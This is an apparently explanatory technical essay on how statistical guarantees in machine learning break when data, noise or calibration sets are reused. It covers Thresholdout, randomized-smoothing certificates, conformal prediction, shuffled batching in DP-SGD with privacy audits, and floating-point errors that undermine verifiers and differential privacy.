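Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program called Thresholdout, through which the analyst queries the holdout set. For each question, it compares the answer on the training set with the answer on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It also adds noise to the threshold and stops answering when the budget runs out.

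The noise gives the program *differential privacy*, which means that changing any one holdout case barely affects the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore learns too little about the holdout set's peculiarities to fit a model to them. Dwork and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every answer is close to the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the analyst overfits only a limited number of times.

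In the experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When the researchers made 20 attributes slightly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. The version they ran gave good estimates, but the guarantee is unproved for it because they set the threshold and the noise lower than the proof requires and used a different kind of noise. By the theorem's formula, answering 10,000 questions to within 4 points at 95% confidence requires about 13 million holdout cases, even with a budget of one.

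### Certificates from random noise

An image classifier may change its answer after an alteration too small for a person to notice. *Randomized smoothing* can certify that no sufficiently small alteration will do this. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer stays the same for every alteration smaller than

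$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*_A is a lower bound on the probability of the most common class, and *p*_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other class. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the radius *R* is 0.64. For comparison, an alteration of size 1 could change a single pixel by 255 brightness levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

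Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates them. The standard procedure first classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class. It then draws 100,000 fresh copies and computes a lower bound on that class's probability that holds with 99.9% confidence. It sets *p*_B to 1 − *p*_A and issues no certificate if *p*_A is one half or less.

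The second sample has to be fresh because the class that wins in the first may have won by chance. Suppose two classes each have a true probability of 50%, so that any certificate would be false, and each has up to a 0.1% chance of receiving a bound above 50%. Software that used one sample for both steps would pick whichever class received such a bound, so its chance of issuing a false certificate could reach 0.2%. If the software chooses the class before drawing the second sample, the chance is at most 0.1%. Using a separate sample takes 100 extra copies, which add only 0.1% to the computation.

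Some reuse is harmless. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) describes a method for certifying an approximate version of a network that has already been certified. The method reuses the original noise to estimate how often the two networks disagree, which is twice as fast as using fresh noise. The new certificate remains valid because the theorem behind it does not assume that this estimate is independent of the earlier one.

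### One noise sample for every image

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, developed a version of smoothing that also accounts for a computer's rounding errors, but its noise takes longer to generate. With fresh noise for every image, certifying one ImageNet image took 129 seconds. They therefore generated the noise once and reused it for all the images, which reduced the time to 8.67 seconds, almost the same as the standard method.

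Each certificate is still valid because the theorem applies to one image at a time, and for any one image the shared noise is as random as fresh noise. However, the failures for different images are no longer independent. Voráček and Hein acknowledge this and note that the literature does not require independence.

Sharing noise across images leaves the guarantee for each image intact but weakens the guarantee for the whole collection, which matters to someone who relies on many certificates together. If each of 1,000 certificates has a 0.001 chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong ones is one, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance of ten or more wrong certificates is about one in nine million. With shared noise, one unlucky draw could spoil many certificates at once, and the expected number implies only that the chance of ten or more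 is at most one in ten, since a higher chance would push the expected number above one. The real chance may be far smaller, but the proof for single certificates does not establish that.

Even the guarantee for each image assumes that nobody used the noise to choose the image or the network. If engineers stored the noise and adjusted a network until its certificates improved with that same noise, the network would depend on the noise, just as the hundredth model depends on the test set.

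### Coverage and exchangeability

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's single answer into a range or set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, describe the common "split" version. The developer sets aside *n* calibration cases that played no part in training and measures the model's error on each. For a new case, the interval extends on both sides of the model's prediction by the *k*-th smallest of these errors, where *k* is (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up. The coverage guarantee is

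$$\Pr\big(Y_{n+1}\in \hat C(X_{n+1})\big)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where *X* stands for the known features of the new case, *Y* for its unknown outcome, Ĉ for the interval and α for the accepted rate of misses.

The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning their joint probability is the same in any order. With 99 calibration cases and α = 10%, the developer uses the 90th smallest error. If there are no ties, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and the interval contains the outcome in 90 of them. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though the intervals will then be wide. If the data drift over time, exchangeability fails. Barber and colleagues show that the resulting loss of coverage is at most the average change in the distribution of the data when the new case swaps places with a calibration case.

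Developers cannot use the calibration set to check coverage. In the example, exactly 90 of the 99 calibration errors are within the threshold because the developer chose the threshold to include that many. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) therefore recommends a separate audit set for measuring how the finished system performs.

### One calibration set for many predictions

The probability in the coverage guarantee is an average over both new cases and calibration sets. A developer who calibrates once has only one calibration set, so the actual coverage may be above or below the target. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, actual coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across calibration sets. A threshold that gives low coverage affects every later prediction, much as an unlucky draw of shared noise affects every image.

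The standard guarantee of conformal prediction holds for any single exchangeable case, however often the developer has used the calibration set before. *When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?* (Balinsky and Balinsky, 2025) therefore seems too strict in saying that the guarantee typically requires a fresh calibration set for each prediction. However, the standard guarantee does not provide a guarantee for all future predictions from the one set the developer has.

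They obtain such a guarantee with Hoeffding's inequality. They gave each of 5,000 calibration images a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct class. The average score was 0.158, so the true average is below 0.178 with about 98% confidence. Because scores are never negative, a true average below 0.178 means that the score can reach 0.89 for at most a fifth of future images. A prediction set that includes every class with a score up to 0.89 therefore contains the correct class for at least 80% of them. This guarantee allows unlimited reuse, with a 2% risk that the calibration set was misleading from the start. It is also rather weak, because the model's top answer alone was right for 86% of test images.

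### Reporting only selected cases

People often want predictions only for the most interesting cases. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug-discovery dataset in which the prediction sets should have missed the truth 1% of the time. Among the sets that contained only the answer "active", more than 30% were wrong. The coverage guarantee still held on average across all compounds, but chemists would have acted on the ones predicted to be active.

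Selection breaks exchangeability because the new case has passed a filter and most calibration cases have not. Jin and Ren's method calibrates only on the calibration cases that would have led to the same selection if they had been in the new case's place. They proved that the coverage guarantee then holds for selected cases under any selection rule that ignores the order of the calibration data.

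The repair is harder when cases arrive one at a time and each selection depends on earlier ones. Sale and Ramdas (2025), in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction*, showed that a method published in 2024 did not have the coverage its proof was supposed to guarantee. The method compared only some of the past decisions about the calibration cases and the new case, so it did not treat them symmetrically. Sale and Ramdas instead keep a calibration case only if every past selection rule would have treated it exactly like the new one. This restores the guarantee but can leave very few calibration cases. In their simulation, about 18% of the resulting intervals were infinitely long, so they contained the true value but gave no information about it. A variant that compares only the most recent decisions reduces this problem.

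### Calibrating in stages

Some systems need several thresholds, each calibrated on the cases that passed the earlier ones. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, give a small example in which reusing calibration cases breaks the guarantee. With 40 calibration cases and two stages, half of the cases should pass each stage, so a new case should pass both with a probability of at least 1/4. If the developer reuses the surviving calibration cases, the probability is only 10/41, or 24.4%, because the case whose score sets the first threshold always passes that stage, while a new case may not. If the developer drops that case before the second stage, the probability rises to 11/41, or 26.8%, and the guarantee holds again.

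This simple correction requires a scoring rule that stays the same throughout. If the developer refits the rule using earlier calibration cases, the new rule may give those cases unusually low scores. Yang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the coverage among cases that reach the stage is

$$\frac{r-u}{f+1},$$

where *u* is the number of reused cases, *f* the number of fresh ones and *r* the rank of the score that sets the threshold (if *r* is smaller than *u*, the coverage can be zero). With 50 reused and 50 fresh cases and a target of 90%, the usual formula picks the 91st smallest score, and coverage could fall to 41/51, or about 80%. The developer would have to pick the 96th to be safe. With no fresh cases at all, the only threshold that is always valid is an infinite one.

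Using a fresh group of cases at every stage restores the guarantee even if the developer refits the scoring rule each time, but each group is then smaller. Yang and colleagues also prove that a compromise works, in which the developer reuses cases while the scoring rule stays fixed and switches to a fresh group after each refit. In their simulation of a three-stage supply chain, using fresh groups gave a final coverage of 81.98%, against a target of 81.82%.

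### Repeating the calibration

A company that wants small prediction sets could calibrate many times and keep the most favourable result. Each calibration is valid on its own, but the guarantee does not hold for a result chosen this way. Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis (2026), in *Replicable Conformal Prediction*, simulated someone who calibrates 20 times and keeps the threshold with the lowest coverage. Coverage fell from 90.03% to 89.20%, just below the 90% target. It falls further when the calibration set is small. By their approximation, choosing among 20 calibrations lowers coverage by about 1.9 standard deviations, so with only 99 cases, coverage would fall to roughly 84%.

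One remedy is to round every threshold up to the next point on a grid, using a shared random number, fixed in advance, to position the grid. Different calibration sets then usually give the same threshold, so there is little to choose from. If two calibrations disagree with probability at most ρ, choosing among *M* of them reduces coverage by at most (*M* − 1)ρ.

Rounding up also makes the prediction sets larger. In a simulated image task, the average set grew from 15 labels to 18 at ρ = 0.1 and to 56 at ρ = 0.01. With 20 calibrations, the bound on the loss of coverage at ρ = 0.1 is 190 percentage points, which guarantees nothing, although the selected threshold still covered 91.7% of cases in the test. At ρ = 0.01, the bound is still 19 points, although selection had no measurable effect on coverage.

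## Shuffled batches in differentially private training

Thresholdout used differential privacy to limit what an analyst could learn about a holdout set. Developers also use differential privacy to protect the people whose data trains a model. The standard training method provably limits what anyone can learn about one person from the result, but the proof assumes that the program picks the examples for each training step in a particular random way. Many programs instead shuffle the data into batches, which is more convenient, and still report the privacy figure from the proof. In 2024, researchers showed that this figure can be several times too low.

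### What epsilon promises

Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records. Compare its dataset with a copy in which a blank replaces the record of one patient, Anna. Training involves randomness, so either dataset could produce many different models. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in this way and any set *E* of possible results,

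$$\Pr[M(D)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E]+\delta.$$

The condition also has to hold with *D* and *D′* swapped. If δ is zero, no result can be more than *e*^ε times as likely with Anna's record as without it. If an attacker starts out 50% sure that her record was in the data, the result can raise that to at most 73% when ε is 1, 95% when ε is 3, and about 99.995% when ε is 10. The second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for results that break the *e*^ε limit. The model can still reveal facts about patients in general, which it could have learned without Anna's record.

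### Private training step by step

Abadi and colleagues introduced *differentially private stochastic gradient descent*, or DP-SGD, in 2016. It changes the ordinary way of training a neural network, in which the program repeatedly computes a *gradient* for each of several examples. A gradient is a list of numbers that indicates how to adjust the model to reduce its error on that example. In DP-SGD, each training step works as follows:

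1. The program draws a batch of examples.
2. It computes each example's gradient and shrinks any gradient longer than a limit *C* to length *C*. This "clipping" limits how much one person can affect the step.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every number in the sum.
4. It divides the result by the intended batch size and adjusts the model.

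Software called a *privacy accountant* then adds up the privacy loss over all the steps and computes ε for a chosen δ.

The noise alone would often give a weak guarantee. At σ = 0.5, for instance, its standard deviation is only half of the largest contribution one person can make. Much of the protection comes from the random choice of batches, since Anna's record takes part in only a few steps and the attacker does not know which. The proof assumes *Poisson subsampling*, in which every record has the same probability *q* of entering each batch, independently of all other records and batches. With *C* = 1 and everyone else's contribution subtracted, the attacker's hardest task at each step is to distinguish between

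$$(1-q)\,\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)+q\,\mathcal N(1,\sigma^2)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where 𝒩 is a normal distribution with the given mean and variance. The first expression describes a step when Anna's record is in the dataset, and the second a step when it is not. Because the draws are independent, the accountant can analyse one step and combine as many copies of it as there are steps.

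Poisson subsampling is awkward to run because it needs random access to the whole dataset, which is slow if the data do not fit in memory. The batches also vary in size, while some machine-learning hardware and software require fixed sizes or work faster with them. Most programs therefore *shuffle* the data, cut it into equal batches and go through them in order. Each pass through the data is an *epoch*. Abadi and colleagues wrote that they shuffled in practice and assumed independent draws to make the analysis easier. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) describes reporting the stronger Poisson guarantee without Poisson subsampling as common but inaccurate.

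### What equal batches reveal

*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed how much difference the shortcut can make. Suppose each batch contains 100 records, every record except Anna's contributes −1, and hers contributes +1. Before noise is added, a batch without her record adds up to −100. Her batch adds up to −98, because her record replaces one that would have contributed −1. If a blank replaces her record, that batch adds up to −99. The other records therefore make it easier for an attacker to find the batch containing her record or the blank. Under Poisson subsampling, Anna's record does not displace anyone else's, and the privacy analysis does not depend on what the others contribute.

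Chua and colleagues used this example to calculate lower bounds on ε for a single epoch.

| Noise σ | Steps | δ | ε with Poisson subsampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | Below 1.96 | Above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | Below 0.031 | Above 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | At most 0.61 | At least 6.53 |
| 1.3 | 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | Below 0.092 | Above 0.83 |

In the first row, ε would be about 11.00 without shuffling, so shuffling gave almost no extra protection. The second row has a similar ratio between the two columns, but both values are small, and an ε of 0.26 would still be a strong guarantee.

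Chua and colleagues proved that, for any amount of noise, shuffling has a smaller δ than Poisson subsampling once ε is large enough. Reported figures that assume Poisson subsampling are therefore too cautious at large ε, but they can overstate privacy at smaller ε. In practice, the shortcut does the most damage when developers use little noise and rely on random batches to bring ε down.

These bounds assume an attacker who sees the noisy sum from every step and a dataset chosen to make the attack easy. A differential privacy guarantee must hold even under those conditions, so the bounds show that the reported ε is wrong. They do not show that an attacker could identify anyone from a typical finished model.

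### How an audit works

An audit tests a privacy claim by attacking the program. The auditor runs it many times, sometimes with a target record and sometimes with a blank in its place, and an attacker guesses which it was. Let α be the rate of false alarms, in which the attacker wrongly guesses that the record was present, and β the rate at which the attacker misses a record that was present. If *E* is the set of results that lead the attacker to guess "present", the definition of differential privacy gives 1 − β ≤ *e*^ε α + δ, and therefore

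$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{1-\beta-\delta}{\alpha}.$$

If an attacker detects the record in half of the training runs that include it and raises false alarms in 1% of the runs that don't, ε is at least 3.9, so a claimed ε of 1 would be false. Auditors use upper confidence limits for both error rates, so that lucky guesses are unlikely to make them reject a true claim.

An audit can refute a claimed ε but cannot confirm it, because a better attack might succeed where the audit's attack failed. The number of runs also limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can establish. Even an attacker who makes no mistakes in 1,000 runs with the record and 1,000 without it can only show, with 95% confidence, that ε is at least about 5.6.

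Audits can also find programming errors. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited the published code for Backpropagation Clipping, a training method that had appeared to outperform the state of the art by a factor of 30. They found with 99.9999999% confidence that the code did not satisfy its claimed guarantee, and traced the failure to a common kind of bug.

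Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025) explain one such bug in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*. The program divided each gradient by the batch size before clipping it, when it should have clipped the gradients first and then divided their sum. With a batch of 100, one person's data could then change the result by up to 100 times as much as the noise was supposed to hide.

The choice of audit also affects how much of a privacy failure is detected. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) tested a program that clipped only the average of the gradients, which leaves no valid guarantee. One kind of audit showed that ε was over 35. Another could not raise the lower bound on ε above 10, so a reader who saw only that result might have thought that some privacy remained.

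### Audits of shuffled training

In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) audited 101 combinations of noise, steps and epochs used for private models in two published papers. One paper reported shuffling the data but calculated ε as if it had used Poisson subsampling. The other did not mention shuffling, but its code shuffled by default. In two-thirds of the settings, the audit found substantially more privacy loss than the Poisson analysis allowed. The table gives the setting with the largest ratio for each dataset, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

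| Dataset | Type of data | Claimed ε | Measured lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places-365 | Images | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| SST-2 | Text | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI | Text | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| MNLI | Text | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Persona-Chat | Text | 2.99 | 11.08 |

These figures come from 10 million runs per setting of a simplified version of DP-SGD that adds up plain numbers instead of gradients. Annamalai and colleagues did not attack the published models themselves. They also chose the attacker's decision threshold on the same runs they used to measure the attacker's success, which they acknowledge is standard in such audits. This reuse could matter for the narrow gap on CIFAR-10, but it is very unlikely to explain a threefold or fourfold difference.

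They then audited real training runs on small neural networks. With a claimed ε of 1 and batches of 100 clothing images, the measured lower bound was 3.46. With batches of 1,000 it was 0.96, which is inconclusive. In these tests, the attacker could choose the target's gradient and insert an opposing gradient into nearly all the other batches. When the attacker could choose only the target's gradient, the measured bound was below the claimed ε in every setting. This fits the explanation by Chua and colleagues, because the opposing gradients make the target's batch easier to find. It also suggests the danger from weaker attackers may be much smaller, although a stronger attack could change that.

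Some programs do not shuffle all the records together. If the data are too large for memory, a program may shuffle only a small section at a time. Others divide the data into batches and then shuffle the batches, so the same records always stay together. Annamalai and colleagues found this order in 290 public code files for non-private training, compared with about 10,800 files that shuffled first. For a claimed ε of 0.1, the audit measured 0.09 with full shuffling, 0.29 when the program shuffled 1,000 of 10,000 records at a time, and 1.00 when it made the batches first.

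### The theory of shuffling in 2026

Che and Xu (2026) note in *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* that nobody has yet found a tight upper bound on ε for shuffled DP-SGD. Chua and colleagues conjecture that their example is the worst case for one epoch. If so, their method could give the exact value of ε. The audits of the simplified algorithm are consistent with the conjecture, because with enough runs they reached the calculated lower bounds but did not exceed them.

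Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, derived a simple formula for how little noise is too little. For one epoch of *M* steps, strong privacy requires

$$\sigma\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln M}}.$$

With 10,000 steps, the threshold is about 0.23. If the noise is lower, some attacker can keep both error rates to about 27% or less, compared with 50% for random guessing, and ε must be at least about 1. This limit is much looser than the numerical bounds in the earlier table. At σ = 0.5, for example, the formula gives no lower bound on ε, although ε is above 10.99. The formula's advantage is that it applies to any number of steps without a new computation.

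Ertan and van Dijk also proved that the same limit holds for Poisson subsampling, up to a constant factor. Switching to the correct sampler therefore does not remove the need for noise. In their experiments, even noise at the threshold made models considerably less accurate.

### Running the sampler that the proof assumes

The most direct repair is to use Poisson subsampling. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to do this for datasets that do not fit in memory. The program randomly chooses the batches for each record, independently of the other records, and many computers working in parallel then group the records by batch. To keep the batch size fixed, the program drops surplus records from batches that are too large and fills small ones with blanks that do not affect training.

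Dropping records departs from the proof, so the researchers corrected for it. If Ψ is the probability that a batch exceeds the maximum size and *T* is the number of steps, they add

$$T(1+e^{\varepsilon})\Psi$$

to δ. A maximum size somewhat above the average makes this term negligible.

They measured the effect on model quality by training models to predict ad clicks, using a dataset of about 46 million examples. At the same noise level, Poisson subsampling gave about the same quality as shuffling. When they gave shuffling the extra noise that their lower bounds require for the same ε, it did worse than Poisson subsampling at small ε and slightly better at large ε. Earlier results for shuffled models therefore looked good partly because the models were trained with too little noise for the privacy claimed. Without privacy protection, Poisson subsampling did somewhat worse than shuffling,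 possibly because it leaves out about 37% of the examples in a single epoch.

A tight limit on batch size causes another problem. If Anna's record leaves a full batch, another record can take its place, so the sum may change by two people's contributions instead of one. The Poisson proof also assumes that nobody sees the batch sizes, but a server that collects contributions from many phones can count them. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026), in *Counting on Dummies*, solve both problems by adding a random number of blank records to each batch before trimming it. Anna's record then changes places with a blank, and observers can no longer infer the true batch size from the visible count. In their tests, privacy loss rose by less than 1% once the average number of blanks equalled the standard deviation of the batch size. For batches of about 10,000 drawn from a much larger dataset, that would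 be roughly 100.

### Other samplers and honest reporting

Developers can also use *random allocation*, a sampler that is easier to run and has its own privacy proof. It assigns each record to a fixed number of randomly chosen steps, independently of the other records. Every record is used equally often, as with shuffling, but adding one to a batch does not push another out. According to *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026), random allocation is slightly more private than Poisson subsampling with the same noise in nearly all settings.

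Che and Xu worked out when developers can reuse the Poisson figures for random allocation. Some accountants track Rényi divergences, which are certain averages of the privacy loss. For whole-number orders of 2 or more, the Poisson values remain valid limits on how visible a record's presence is. The substitution is unsound for the most precise accountants, which track the whole curve of δ against ε, because Poisson subsampling is more private than random allocation on part of that curve. Developers can instead use a slightly higher sampling rate in the Poisson formula or calculate the curve for random allocation directly.

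Someone who has already trained a model on shuffled data can still report a valid guarantee, though a weaker one. Chua and colleagues proved that shuffling is never less private than going through the data in a fixed order, for which the exact ε is easy to calculate. In their first example, the developer would have to report an ε of 11, a weak guarantee, instead of 1.96. At minimum, a report should name both the sampler used in training and the one assumed in the privacy calculation. Google's TensorFlow Privacy library includes a function that writes a privacy statement, with a reminder that the calculation assumes Poisson subsampling.

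### What NIST asks evaluators to check

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its final advice on judging such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Special Publication 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The guidelines are for organisations that use or buy privacy software. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody could re-identify a person in a database.

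Under the guidelines, evaluators should consider every aspect of a guarantee, not just ε. The guidelines also describe "privacy hazards" that arise when people put the mathematics into practice. In slides about the 2023 draft, NIST listed the choice and interpretation of ε as the first hazard and faulty algorithms as the second. It warned that implementation bugs are easy to introduce and hard to detect, and recommended using well-tested libraries.

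A well-tested library is not enough if its accountant assumes a different sampler from the one the training program uses. The accountant may also contain a mistake. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes audits of a program's internal steps and reports code that calculated its sampling rate from the exact number of records. That number changes when one person joins or leaves the dataset, so using it violates the guarantee for small datasets. An evaluator also has to check how the program generates its noise, because *Are We There Yet?* (2021) showed that floating-point rounding can reveal whether a batch contained a particular record.

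## Proofs over real numbers, programs in floating point

A training program that draws its batches exactly as a privacy proof requires can still depart from the proof in its arithmetic. Proofs about privacy and about neural networks usually assume real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Computers mostly use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. This makes arithmetic fast enough for networks that perform millions of operations on each input. The rounding errors are usually tiny, but researchers have used them to find false robustness certificates and to break privacy guarantees.

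### Why the order of addition matters

A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with a sign, some significant digits and an exponent. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but the next number it can represent is 16,777,218. If a program adds 1 to 2²⁴, the result lies halfway between the two, and the usual rule rounds it back down. Therefore

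$$(2^{24}+1)-2^{24}=0,\qquad\text{but}\qquad(2^{24}-2^{24})+1=1.$$

With real numbers, both answers would be 1. The 64-bit format also gives 1 both times, but it has the same problem at 2⁵³.

Neural networks consist largely of long sums, and chips and software libraries add the terms in whatever order is fastest. A graphics processor (GPU), for example, splits a sum among many parallel units and then combines their partial sums. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) notes that the order can depend on the hardware, the library, the memory size and the number of inputs processed together, and may even vary at random. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025), ONNX, the common format for exchanging networks, does not prescribe an order, so the same network can give different outputs on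 different machines.

### Two meanings of soundness

A neural-network verifier often tries to prove that no change of size ε or less to a given image alters the network's answer. Let *f*(*x*) be the score of the original answer minus the highest score among the other answers. The verifier must prove that *f*(*x′*) ≥ 0 for every image *x′* within ε of the original.

A verifier is sound if whatever it certifies is true, but the certificate could be about either of two networks. Szász and colleagues call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its certificates are true of the ideal network, which computes with real numbers. It is *practically sound* if they are true of the deployed network. In that case,

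$$z\ge 0\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ and every } z\in r(x'),$$

where *r*(*x′*) is the set of all outputs that the machine might compute for *x′*. A verifier that does its own calculations in exact arithmetic is still only theoretically sound, because the deployed network continues to round.

### The first systematic search

Researchers had occasionally seen verifiers give wrong results on large benchmarks. Jia and Rinard (2020) were the first to look for such errors systematically, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They tested MIPVerify, a verifier designed to either prove a network robust or produce a counterexample. They trained one network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on small photographs (CIFAR-10), and chose 32 certified images for each.

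They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then searched the certified range for an image that the running network classified differently. They repeated this for five ways of computing the network's image filters and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, which is faster than the other methods but has larger rounding errors, failed in 32 of its 64 cases. The others failed in 8 to 18 each.

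Jia and Rinard deliberately moved the images to the edge of what MIPVerify would certify, so these figures do not mean that a quarter of its certificates are false. An engineer might therefore verify a network for ε = 0.1 and claim only 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this margin gives no guarantee, because the error can be much larger in some networks.

### Networks that depend on the machine

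Szász and colleagues make the broader claim that no verifier they know of is practically sound in general. This includes verifiers that control their own rounding with *interval arithmetic*, which replaces every number with a lower and an upper bound and always rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. The final interval is certain to contain the exact answer, but it may not contain the answer that the deployed machine computes.

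Suppose a verifier adds 1, 1, 2⁵³ and −2⁵³ in that order in the 64-bit format. Every step is exact, so the lower and upper bounds are both 2. A machine that starts with 2⁵³ and then adds the 1s loses each of them to rounding, so after adding −2⁵³ it gets 0, which is outside the bounds. Szász and colleagues proved that such cases exist under every standard rounding rule if the machine may add numbers in any order.

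To test actual verifiers, they built networks that recognise digits with 98.11% accuracy in some computing environments and 0.11% in others. One network switched between the two when the number of images processed together changed from 1 to 10, on the same GPU and with the same library. They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images per network. A practically sound verifier would have certified none of the images.

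| What the network's behaviour depends on | Configurations that caught the problem |
|---|---|
| Order of addition, easiest test | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder test | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest test | 0 of 10 |
| 32-bit or 64-bit numbers | 0 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes in the harder test to luck, since nothing in those verifiers guarantees them.

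In the hardest test, the network never misbehaved in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, so the verifiers failed only if one expects them to cover every possible order of operations. The result for number formats is more serious, because that network misclassified nearly everything in the other format. All the networks were malicious, so the experiment does not show that ordinary networks behave this way. It matters most to someone who relies on a verifier to approve a network from an untrusted supplier.

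Practical soundness is also computationally harder to achieve. If the machine always adds numbers in the same known order, a verifier can follow that order with interval arithmetic, and its bounds will cover the machine's output. Otherwise it has to find the orders that produce the lowest and highest outputs, and even ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways. Obvious candidates, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always give the lowest result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme orders is NP-hard, which would mean that probably no method is fast in every case. They have not proved this, but other researchers had already proved that a very similar problem is NP-hard. Verifying the ideal network exactly is also NP-hard, so a practically sound verifier might have to solve two NP-hard problems at once.

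### A dispute over randomized smoothing

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, looked for false certificates without altering the networks or the original images. They started with linear classifiers, for which a simple formula gives the exact distance to the nearest image that gets a different answer. Rounding can make the computed distance slightly too large. In one example, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925, but a slightly smaller alteration, of size 333.6087764918924, changed the answer.

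For linear classifiers of handwritten digits, this search succeeded on up to 23.24% of images. But the program also rounds when it measures the size of an alteration, so some of the altered images may lie just outside the radius. When Jin and colleagues instead used a guaranteed upper bound on the size, the highest success rate fell to 0.16%. They also tested two neural-network verifiers, using only the rounded sizes. One wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images, and the other wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 on an ordinarily trained network.

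Jin and colleagues also reported violations of randomized smoothing, which certifies the most common answer among many noisy copies of an image. The certificates should be wrong at most 0.1% of the time, but the attack succeeded on up to 21.11% of certified images. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result and suggested two reasons. First, Jin and colleagues apparently counted an attack as successful if most noisy copies of the altered image got a different answer. A narrow majority can be due to chance, so they should have checked that the difference was statistically reliable. Second, they tried up to 1,000 altered versions of each image, which made it more likely that at least one would appear to succeed by chance.

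The original figures support this criticism. The success rate was 21.11% with 100 noisy copies per image but fell to 4.79% with 10,000 copies and the same amount of noise, as one would expect if many of the successes were due to chance. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the failures that smoothing allows. Their results for smoothing are therefore doubtful, but the criticism does not affect their results for linear classifiers and verifiers, which involve no random sampling.

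Voráček and Hein agree that smoothing is unsound in floating point, and they constructed their own counterexample. Their classifier was certified to give the same answer within a radius of 1.26 of an input, but it gave a different answer for another input only 0.82 away. The smoothing theorem relies on the noisy copies of two similar images being largely interchangeable. But in floating point, the original number limits which results adding noise can produce. This gives little information about a single number, but across the thousands of numbers in an image it can be enough to tell which of two similar images a noisy copy came from. For a typical small photograph, Voráček and Hein could find a very similar one for which the chance that a noisy copy of the first was also a possible copy of the second was at most about one in five million.

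Their repair uses whole brightness levels. The software calculates the exact probability of each noisy level in advance and then picks a level with random integers, so it never adds floating-point noise to the image. This adds almost no time if the software reuses its noise across images. For the ordinary networks they tested, the certified radii were almost the same as before. Rounding inside the network doesn't void the guarantee as long as the network runs the same way during certification and in use, because the theorem allows any classifier. The method works best for data that already have discrete values, as images do. Other data require slower sampling or slightly smaller radii.

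### Gaps in privacy noise

The same kind of rounding had already undermined differential privacy, which requires that one person's record barely change the probability of any result. A common way to meet this requirement is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution to a statistic, such as the number of patients with a disease, before publishing it. In theory, the noise can then produce any published value, whatever the true number is.

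Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, found that the textbook method of generating this noise leaves gaps between the floating-point values it can produce, and that the gaps fall in different places for different true numbers. A published value might be possible if the number of patients is 100 but impossible if it is 101, so an attacker who knows everyone else's record can tell whether the last patient has the disease. This breaks the guarantee whatever ε a system reported. A few queries were enough, and all four public general-purpose systems were vulnerable.

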